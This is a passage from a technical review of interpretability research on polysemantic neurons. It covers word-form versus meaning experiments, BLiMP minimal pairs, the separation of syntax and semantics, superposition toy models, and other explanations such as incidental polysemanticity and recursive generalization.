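A crossed design separates only the properties that the researcher varies. In the sentences above, the legal examples share legal words as well as a legal subject, so a neuron that responds to the word "lease" could appear to respond to legal meaning. Researchers can guard against this by expressing the same content in different words. The contract researchers did this by replacing "lessee" with "tenant" and moving definitions into separate sentences, without changing what the contracts meant.

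A neuron that fires on both lending banks and river banks may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested for this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* by varying word form and meaning independently. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, illustrated here with the word "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" the lender and "bank" of a river |
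| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "dance" |

The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people marked the dictionary sense of each word. Only 251 of these words had suitable synonyms. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the researchers recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at the target word in each sentence. They compared sentences mainly by the cosine similarity of these activations, which is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

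In all nine models, sharing a word form produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In Llama-2-70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. To compare layers and models, the researchers used a "lexical contribution ratio":

R_lex = (M_same word, different meaning − M_different word, same meaning) / (M_both same − M_both different)

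M is the average overlap in a condition. If a shared word form adds f to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio equals (f − m) / (f + m). It is 0 when form and meaning contribute equally and 1 when only form contributes. The researchers found little interaction between form and meaning, which supports treating their effects as additive. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the effects are additive, a shared word form adds about 6.7 times as much overlap as a shared meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last.

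Much of this is expected, because a model starts with the same vector for every occurrence of a word, apart from any information about position, and later layers have to work out which sense applies. Models such as GPT-2 also process text from left to right, so at "bank" in "the bank of the river" they have not yet processed "river". For GPT-2's raw token vectors, before any layer has processed them, the ratio is already 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit this overlap, because in every left-to-right model they checked, the ratio is slightly higher in the first layer than in the raw vectors. But in GPT-2 it drops to 0.63 by the second layer. The simplest interpretation is that the word's form comes in with the input and its influence fades, without disappearing, as the model takes in the context. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences with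 20 nouns and three models, and word form again produced more overlap.

### Sense-selective neurons and form detectors

Overlap describes whole layers. To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa used a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations on sentences with senses A and B of a word, and σ is the pooled standard deviation within the two senses. The researchers called a neuron sense-selective for that word if the index was above 2. They called it sense-blind if the index was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective in any layer.

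The index needs a fair number of sentences per sense to be reliable. The dataset has about ten per sense on average, but only five for some words. With five, a neuron with no preference and normally distributed activations would score above 2 by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, which is more than the share the researchers found. With ten, it would do so about 0.03 percent of the time.

Ait Hou and Hwa also identified "form detectors" without using the sense labels, because labeling neurons by sense and then finding that they ignore sense would be circular. A form detector for "bank" activates similarly on all sentences with "bank" and differently on sentences about other words. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective. So a neuron that appears to combine unrelated concepts may be responding to a word they share, and the researchers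 recommend checking for this in the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

But this correction explains only some of the mixed neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for form detectors, 6.5 percent of the neurons labeled polysemantic in a middle layer of GPT-2 lost the label. The average across layers was 10.4 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds because they adjusted for only the 50 strongest form detectors per word.

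SAEs do not remove the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18 and 36 percent of the SAE features active on the ambiguous words were sense-blind, depending on the layer. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. These percentages do not apply to all SAE features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that only 1.48 percent of the features in GPT-2 Small were dominated by a single word and its variants, though its criteria were much stricter.

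A feature can also be sense-blind without responding to word form. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is an SAE feature that responds similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that fires that often can't identify any particular word and might respond to something much more general.

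### How specific the ablations were

If sense-selective neurons carry the meaning of a word, ablating those for one sense should worsen predictions for that sense but not for the other. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 on 53 words. They replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the ambiguous word with their averages and measured the change in perplexity on sentences using each sense. "Specificity" is the size of the difference between the two changes.

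| Neurons ablated | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The researchers report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, which matches the average of the two selective groups, 1.59, divided by 0.24. But the two groups differed greatly. Ablating the sense-B neurons was about eight times as specific as ablating random neurons, while ablating the sense-A neurons was only about twice as specific. The random ablation also changed perplexity on sense-A sentences more than the sense-A ablation did, though in the opposite direction. The evidence is therefore strong for sense B but weak for sense A.

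Other tests support this, though the effects are modest. Before ablation, GPT-2 favored words that fit the correct sense 73 percent of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the next-token probabilities three to five times as much as ablating matched sense-blind or random groups. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

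Distinguishing sense-selective neurons from sense-blind ones has some practical use. A classifier that used only the most sense-selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified a word's sense 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for one that used all neurons. But a classifier that used sense-blind neurons was still right 83.6 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense, and some may come from combining weak preferences across many neurons. Edits to a model's knowledge about one sense of a word also affected the other sense slightly less when they were limited to sense-selective neurons.

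This design compares words and their meanings, but doesn't test punctuation or syntax. Because both senses of each word belong to the same part of speech, a neuron that fires on every noun would count as sense-blind, just like one that fires only on "bank". A researcher has to vary the grammar to tell these two neurons apart.

### Minimal pairs for grammar

Linguists isolate a point of grammar with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that point. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the most widely used English collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), to find out which rules of grammar language models know. It covers 67 grammatical contrasts in 12 broader categories, with 1,000 pairs for each contrast. Here are examples from four of the categories.

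| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |

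A program generated the sentences by filling in templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so neither length nor rare words should reveal which one is acceptable. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. The researchers asked 20 people about each pair in a sample, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4 percent of the pairs.

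Minimal pairs can also test a neuron. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a grammatical SAE feature should keep responding to its contrast when the words change, while a lexical feature may stop responding. This rule works equally well for neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used BLiMP's minimal pairs to find the residual-stream coordinates that respond most to each contrast.

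If a neuron fires more on "These casseroles disgusts" than on "These casseroles disgust", it might be detecting the error or just the word "disgusts". To find out, the researcher adds "This casserole disgusts" and "This casserole disgust", so that each verb form appears once correctly and once incorrectly. This is another crossed design, with subject number and verb form as the factors. A neuron that detects the error shows a large interaction between them, while one that only recognizes "disgusts" shows an effect of verb form and no interaction. BLiMP includes such complementary pairs where possible.

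BLiMP has weaknesses as a test of neurons. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes its templates because the sentences they produce vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the oddity can't explain a difference between them. This defense works well for comparing probabilities, but less well for studying how a neuron behaves in ordinary text.

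Some of BLiMP's contrasts also involve meaning. For instance, "Many girls insulted themselves" is correct and "Many girls insulted herself" is not, because the pronoun has to fit the people it refers to. BLiMP also compares correct sentences with incorrect ones, so it can miss a neuron that responds to a structure in both. The Pythia neuron that fires on passive verbs, for example, could fire equally on correct and incorrect passives. A better test for it would compare "The judge dismissed the case" with "The case was dismissed by the judge", which are both correct and mean the same thing. A neuron that responds to semicolons would also need new pairs, since none of BLiMP's 12 categories concerns punctuation.

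To test whether a neuron is selective for concepts, a researcher needs pairs that differ in meaning but share the same grammar. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses BLiMP for English grammar and a second set of minimal pairs for concepts, with similar sets for Chinese and German. Comparing the same neuron's responses to both kinds of pairs can show whether it responds to grammar, concepts or both.

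### How far meaning and syntax separate in the whole representation

A neuron might mix meaning and syntax because the model never represents them separately. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, represents them separately in its residual stream. They combined the vectors of a sentence's tokens into one vector, then tried to remove the sentence's syntax or meaning from that vector.

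To represent syntax, they collected sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". Averaging the vectors of such sentences should cancel out their meanings and leave the shared structure. To represent the meaning of a sentence, they averaged the vectors of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. This also reduces the influence of English word forms. They then removed an average S from a sentence vector X with the formula

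X − (X · S / |S|²) S

which subtracts the part of X that points along S and leaves the rest unchanged.

They ran two tests on the results. In the first, a simple classifier had to identify which of 96 part-of-speech sequences the sentence had. In the second, the sentence's own paraphrase had to be among the three paraphrases most similar to the sentence. The table gives the share of correct answers in the best layer.

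| Removed from the sentence vector | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random syntactic average | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| A random semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the syntactic average eliminated most part-of-speech information and made paraphrases slightly easier to find. Removing the semantic average made paraphrases harder to find and did not affect the classifier. Syntax and meaning separate well on these tests, although the 0.66 shows that much of the meaning remained.

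Acevedo and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with a different measure, which checks whether sentences that are close neighbors have paraphrases that are also close neighbors. By this measure, removing the syntactic average noticeably weakened the match in meaning, especially in the middle layers, while removing the semantic average still barely affected the match in syntax. They suggest this is because the syntactic average includes information that affects meaning, such as where each noun stands in relation to the verb. They found the same general pattern in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

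The separation is therefore only partial. It also covers only some of what the vectors contain, since even in the middle layers the syntactic and semantic averages together accounted for at most about 40 percent of a sentence vector's squared length. The sentences tested were also no more than ten words long.

A model can represent meaning and syntax largely separately and still have neurons that respond to both, because a single neuron's input weights can overlap with both a semantic and a syntactic direction.

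## The superposition explanation

If a model has more features to represent than neurons, training can give one neuron weights for two unrelated features. On this account, a mixed neuron is a side effect of having too few neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works out the idea in detail and shows that very small networks do represent features this way.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A model can give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, any feature whose direction overlaps with it seems to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens,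 because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. A nonlinear function can also remove small false signals.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues invented their features, so they always knew what the network was supposed to represent. They trained it to squeeze a list x of n feature values into a smaller number m of dimensions and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

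ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction the network uses for one feature, and b is a list of constants that it learns along with W. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the sum, over all features and examples, of

I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, or how heavily errors on it count.

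Without the ReLU, the network stored only the m most important features, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the least important features began sharing dimensions first, and this spread to the most important ones as the features became sparser.

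Opposite pairs were especially common. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average stored feature took up half a dimension over a wide range of sparsities.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the network has one dimension and there are two equally important features, A and B, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store both features with opposite signs by setting W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so that h = A − B.

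| Features present | Probability | h | Recovered A and B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| B only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

When only A is present, the network computes 1 for A and −1 for B, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. It makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². If it instead drops B and keeps A, it makes an error of 1 whenever B is present, or p on average. Sharing is therefore better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with B dropped.

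A network that also adjusts b and the size of its weights can lower both errors. When p is below one half, the lowest error it can reach by sharing is 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is still smaller than p(1 − p), the lowest it can reach by dropping B.

Importance changes the threshold. If errors on B count only a quarter as much as errors on A, sharing costs 1.25p² and dropping B costs 0.25p, so sharing wins only when p is below 0.2. Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the extra feature the whole dimension. (Their features could take any value between 0 and 1, so their exact thresholds differ from these.)

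### Packing concepts with punctuation

Real features differ in frequency and are rarely independent. In the calculation above, the loss from sharing is twice the probability that both features are present, while the loss from dropping the rarer feature is the probability of that feature. So sharing is better whenever the more common feature is present in less than half of the cases where the rarer one is.

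In the invented corpus used earlier, the legal feature is present on 110 of every 10,000 tokens, the semicolon feature on 50, and both together on 10. A network with only one dimension for the two features would share it between them, because sharing would give a total squared error of 20, while ignoring semicolons would give 50.

In a network with thousands of features, it also matters which ones are packed together, and punctuation is a poor candidate because it is so frequent. Suppose that commas make up 5 percent of tokens and that two rare concepts each occur on 0.01 percent, all independently. Packing one concept with the comma adds an expected loss of 2 × 0.05 × 0.0001, which is 500 times the loss from packing the two concepts together. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect of frequency in the toy model. When they made one of the five features in the pentagon more frequent, the other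 four moved away from it.

But sharing causes no interference between features that never occur together. A comma token is never a name token, so a network could store "this token is a comma" and "this token is a name" in opposite directions. In the toy model, features that could not occur together tended to end up in opposite directions. This helps only with features that identify the current token. A topic such as law lasts for whole passages, and attention can carry it to the commas and semicolons within them, so a feature for law and a feature for commas can occur together.

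By contrast, the toy model stored features that often occur together at right angles if it had room and side by side if it didn't. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction for what they had in common. The invented law neuron might represent a merged feature, such as legal drafting, which would be a more ordinary kind of compression than superposition. Superposition is a better explanation for mixtures of features that rarely occur together, such as the neuron in Anthropic's small model that responded to academic citations and Korean text.

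### Superposition, rotation and polysemanticity

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to more than one feature, and superposition is one possible cause, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

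The simplest way for this to happen is a rotation. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and only two features, ℓ for law and s for semicolons, and that the activations are

h₁ = 0.8ℓ + 0.6s

h₂ = −0.6ℓ + 0.8s

The features lie at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic. Two neurons have enough dimensions for two features, and the features do not interfere, since 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ is exactly ℓ and 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is exactly s. A note in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, calls this a "trivial" kind of distributed representation because it leaves the geometry unchanged. If the same two neurons also represented a third independent feature, no weighted sums could recover all three exactly. In practice, researchers address superposition with sparse autoencoders, which have many more units than the layer has dimensions, whereas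 a change of coordinates would be enough to undo a rotation.

Rotation matters most in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that transforming a residual stream vector and applying the reverse transformation to the weights that read it leaves the model's computation unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is little reason to expect features to line up with them. The BERT units that seemed to change their meaning from corpus to corpus were coordinates of a vector, so rotation could account for some of their mixed responses. In an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

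Both explanations assume that features are directions whose contributions add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives some evidence against this. Hewitt trained one steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and a pair of vectors that each make it do one task but together make it do an unrelated one. These results show that a model can respond to directions in very nonlinear ways, but not that its own features usually behave like this, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties.

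### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so its m dimensions resemble the coordinates of a residual stream more than the neurons of an MLP block. The layer only stores and retrieves features, without computing anything new from them. Storing two features as opposite signs of one dimension also fails in an ungated neuron, because GELU would erase nearly all of the negative one. A gated neuron could store one feature on each sign, as long as its gate is open for both.

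Plain neurons could still share features if each feature activated a group of neurons. For example, four neurons can form six pairs, so they can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Suppose law activates neurons 1 and 2, and semicolons activate neurons 1 and 3. A later layer can detect law by computing ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is 1 when law is present and 0 when one of the other five features is present instead. Each neuron responds to three features and looks polysemantic, yet the later layer can tell all six apart. This works only when one feature is present at a time. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 3 and another activates 2 and 4, all four neurons fire, and all six features seem to be present.

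The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues combined to detect "social security" fit this picture.

To see whether networks could compute with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by this method. When features were dense, each neuron handled a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and gradient descent found useful approximations even when every neuron responded to several features. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more minor features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker ones come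 from a mix of features. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models, where the examples that activate a neuron most strongly often look cleaner than the rest.

The network also learned a way to limit interference. In simplified form, one neuron computes ReLU(2a − ½b) and feeds the outputs for a and b with weights of ½ and 2, respectively. When b is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to b's output and an unwanted ¼ to a's. When a is 1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to a's output but an unwanted 4 to b's. A second neuron then pushes b's output below zero, and a final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

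In theory, a single MLP layer can compute far more features than it has neurons. Given m sparse features, there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the layer can closely approximate whether both features in each pair are present. The number of neurons this requires grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes two difficulties that this kind of work can conflate. A model may have to compute with features that already overlap in its input, or it may have too few neurons for everything it has to compute, and either difficulty can occur without the other.

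Other effects can also look like computation in superposition. One toy network with 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features, and it did better than it would have by giving half the features one neuron each and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this advantage to an unintended effect of the setup, in which a noisy residual connection mixed the inputs together and carried this mixing into the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. A later version without the residual connection, trained with a loss that penalized large errors more heavily, did share neurons among features. So small networks can compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on details such as the loss, and language models are trained with a different loss from any of these toy networks.

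### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models. Cammarata rejects superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons. Linsefors (27 November 2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. Linsefors uses "superposition" for any method of storing extra features that relies on nearly perpendicular directions.

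Linsefors first argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because a model has dozens of layers and small errors in one become inputs to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) had already run into this problem in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, while designing a large network that runs many small ones, or circuits, on shared neurons. In an earlier version of the design, the errors grew out of control over several layers. In the newer design, most of the remaining error comes from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be idle, and it works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons.

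Trained models do tolerate some noise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines the direct connections between the parts of a trained one-layer transformer. Some of these connections are useless or harmful, and exist only because the parts have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. This supports the half of Linsefors's claim that concerns the residual stream. The noise argument alone cannot establish the other half, because it rules out superposition everywhere and doesn't show where a model would avoid it.

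That depends on where space is scarcest in the model, which Linsefors argues is the residual stream. The dimensions of Qwen3-8B make this plausible. Its 442,368 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, so there are 108 neurons per coordinate. Features that later layers use must share those coordinates.

The neurons may also lack room for every feature, even though the residual stream has a greater need for superposition. Language models store information about a huge number of people, places and events, and Elhage and colleagues note that many of these probably come up less than once in a million tokens. If every fact needed its own feature in the MLP blocks, even 442,368 neurons might be too few.

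But a model can store more facts than it has neurons without giving each fact its own feature. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting the weights of an MLP block, without training, so that it stores a chosen list of facts. The number of weights needed to store F facts this way grows in proportion to F log F, the best possible rate, and earlier experiments had found that language models come close to it. The number of facts a model can store is therefore limited by its number of weights, and each neuron in Qwen3-8B has about 12,000 of them.

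Neurons can also represent facts in combination. If separate neurons respond to "chemist", "Polish" and "Nobel Prize", together they can help identify Marie Curie, even though none of them represents her specifically or represents two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found something like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

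Shone and Dunlap also tested a more direct consequence of packing. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would tend to add both to the residual stream whenever either one activated it, as the invented law neuron does. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This favors Linsefors's view, though the figure depends on which concepts one counts as unrelated.

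A model could limit noise by correcting errors as it goes, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile, since the correction itself takes up neurons. The best evidence that models do something like this comes from *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). Small changes to the residual stream in an early layer have almost no effect on later layers, while changes beyond a certain size have a large effect. If this happens because the model removes noise, the model should be more sensitive to a change along a real feature than to a change along a mixture of two features, which is more likely to be noise.

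To test this, the researchers measured how far they had to push the residual stream along each of two directions, and along mixtures of the two, before the later layers changed noticeably. They fitted the results to the curve

(a / A)^k + (b / B)^k = 1

Here a and b are the two parts of a mixed push that is just large enough, and A and B are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If k is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If k is larger, mixtures need a larger push than pure directions. The main candidate features came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These are the median values of k in Gemma-2-9B.

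| Directions | Median k |
|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.30 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in ordinary text | 1.97 |

Five other models showed the same result for concepts. The effect is small, since with k at 2.3 an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5 percent larger than either direction alone. The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, k was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from those features.

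Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the insensitivity to small changes might have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back toward normal ones. Even if the insensitivity is error correction, it would only weaken Linsefors's doubt about the drawbacks of superposition. It would not show that neurons are in superposition, because a neuron devoted to one feature could also correct errors by ignoring weak inputs and writing a clean copy of strong ones.

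Linsefors's last argument concerns VPD, a method described in Goodfire's report *Interpreting LM Parameters*. VPD splits a language model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a small fraction of which should be needed for any one input. Linsefors points out that VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If each neuron had several unrelated functions, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons.

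This count could be too low, though, because VPD looks for a simple decomposition that reproduces the model's behavior, and it could merge several rare computations or miss them. Superposition should affect rare features most. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* instead uses a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. That estimate depends just as heavily on whether the autoencoder has found the model's real features, so neither method can yet establish how many features a layer of neurons holds.

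## Explanations that do not need superposition

A neuron can respond to two unrelated features even when its layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. It can also look mixed when it isn't, because the people reading its examples have missed what the examples have in common. Researchers have proposed several causes: chance at the start of training, gradual growth from one use to another, a shared output, and early layers that respond to a word's form before its meaning is settled. The cause could differ between neurons in the same model, and any of these causes could produce a neuron that seems to respond to both law and punctuation.

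### Two features on one neuron by chance

Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature overlaps slightly more with one neuron than with any other. Training can amplify this small difference until only that neuron represents the feature. If two features initially overlap most with the same neuron, it may end up representing both. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity.

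They studied a network much like the toy model of superposition, but with n features and at least as many neurons, m. Each feature i has a list W_i of m weights, one per neuron. Training minimizes the sum, over all features, of

(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik|

The term (1 − |W_i|²)² is smallest when the network recovers feature i at full strength. The sum over j penalizes overlap with other features, and the sum over k, multiplied by a small constant λ, pushes every weight toward zero.

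The push toward full strength increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the λ penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. So, leaving aside overlap and constant factors, a weight grows only if it is larger than λ / (1 − |W_i|²). This threshold rises as the feature nears full strength, so the weights drop out one by one until a single neuron is left.

The chance that two features start out strongest on the same neuron is 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the larger weight drives out the smaller. If the signs are opposite, W_i · W_j is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing separates the features. About half of the collisions therefore survive:

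expected number of shared neurons ≈ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons, a quarter of the total. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, it still gives about 4. The researchers trained networks across this range, and the results fit the formula well.

The weak point is that each training example contained only one feature. When two features with opposite signs on one neuron are both present, they cancel out, so training on examples that often contain both would favor separating them. The researchers reply that most unrelated features seldom occur together. But in the invented corpus from earlier sections, a fifth of semicolons close a legal clause, so keeping a chance pairing of law and semicolons would hurt the network's performance. Pairing semicolons with first names would do less harm, since no token is both.

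The mechanism also requires something that favors sparse activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that either a penalty or noise can do this, and that Lecomte and colleagues observed the effect in trained networks, though in simplified settings. It is less clear how strongly language model training favors such pairings.

Pairings that arise by chance should also change when the starting weights change. But Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure recurs across models with different architectures and training, which chance alone would not explain.

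### Growth from one use to the next

Cammarata argues that most neurons that look mixed began with one use and spread step by step to related ones, a process he calls "recursive generalization". In the essay's main example from language, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find it responding to a pair of letters and an apparently unrelated phrase.

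A neuron that responds to both legal language and semicolons could develop in the same way, through small steps. During training, it might first respond to the semicolons between items in a statute, then also to phrases such as "provided that", which often follow them, and eventually to legal terms such as "plaintiff".

Most of the evidence comes from vision, particularly InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, an educational website, gives the usual argument that these have nothing in common. If the neuron detected something like sleekness, images of snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but in experiments such neurons responded only to cats and cars.

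Cammarata now says that the neuron detects a V shape. Gao's (2026) article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round objects, such as balls and wheels, have the opposite effect. We would expect extra examples like these if the neuron responds to a shared feature.

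On this account, the older method misled researchers. It used an algorithm to adjust an image until the image activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Cats and dogs are so common in ImageNet, the photographs used for training, that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have left-right symmetry, and they help classify both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows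 of no other published circuit with the structure that *Zoom In* reported.

The retrained models are stronger evidence because they test the effect of giving a network more or less capacity. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had neurons for many kinds of car. Even in the original architecture, which still produced messy later layers, the least interpretable neurons had expanded during training to cover adjacent concepts.

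In the most extreme test that Gao describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable and did a broader job than before, although superposition had seemed likely because the signal had no way around this layer. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

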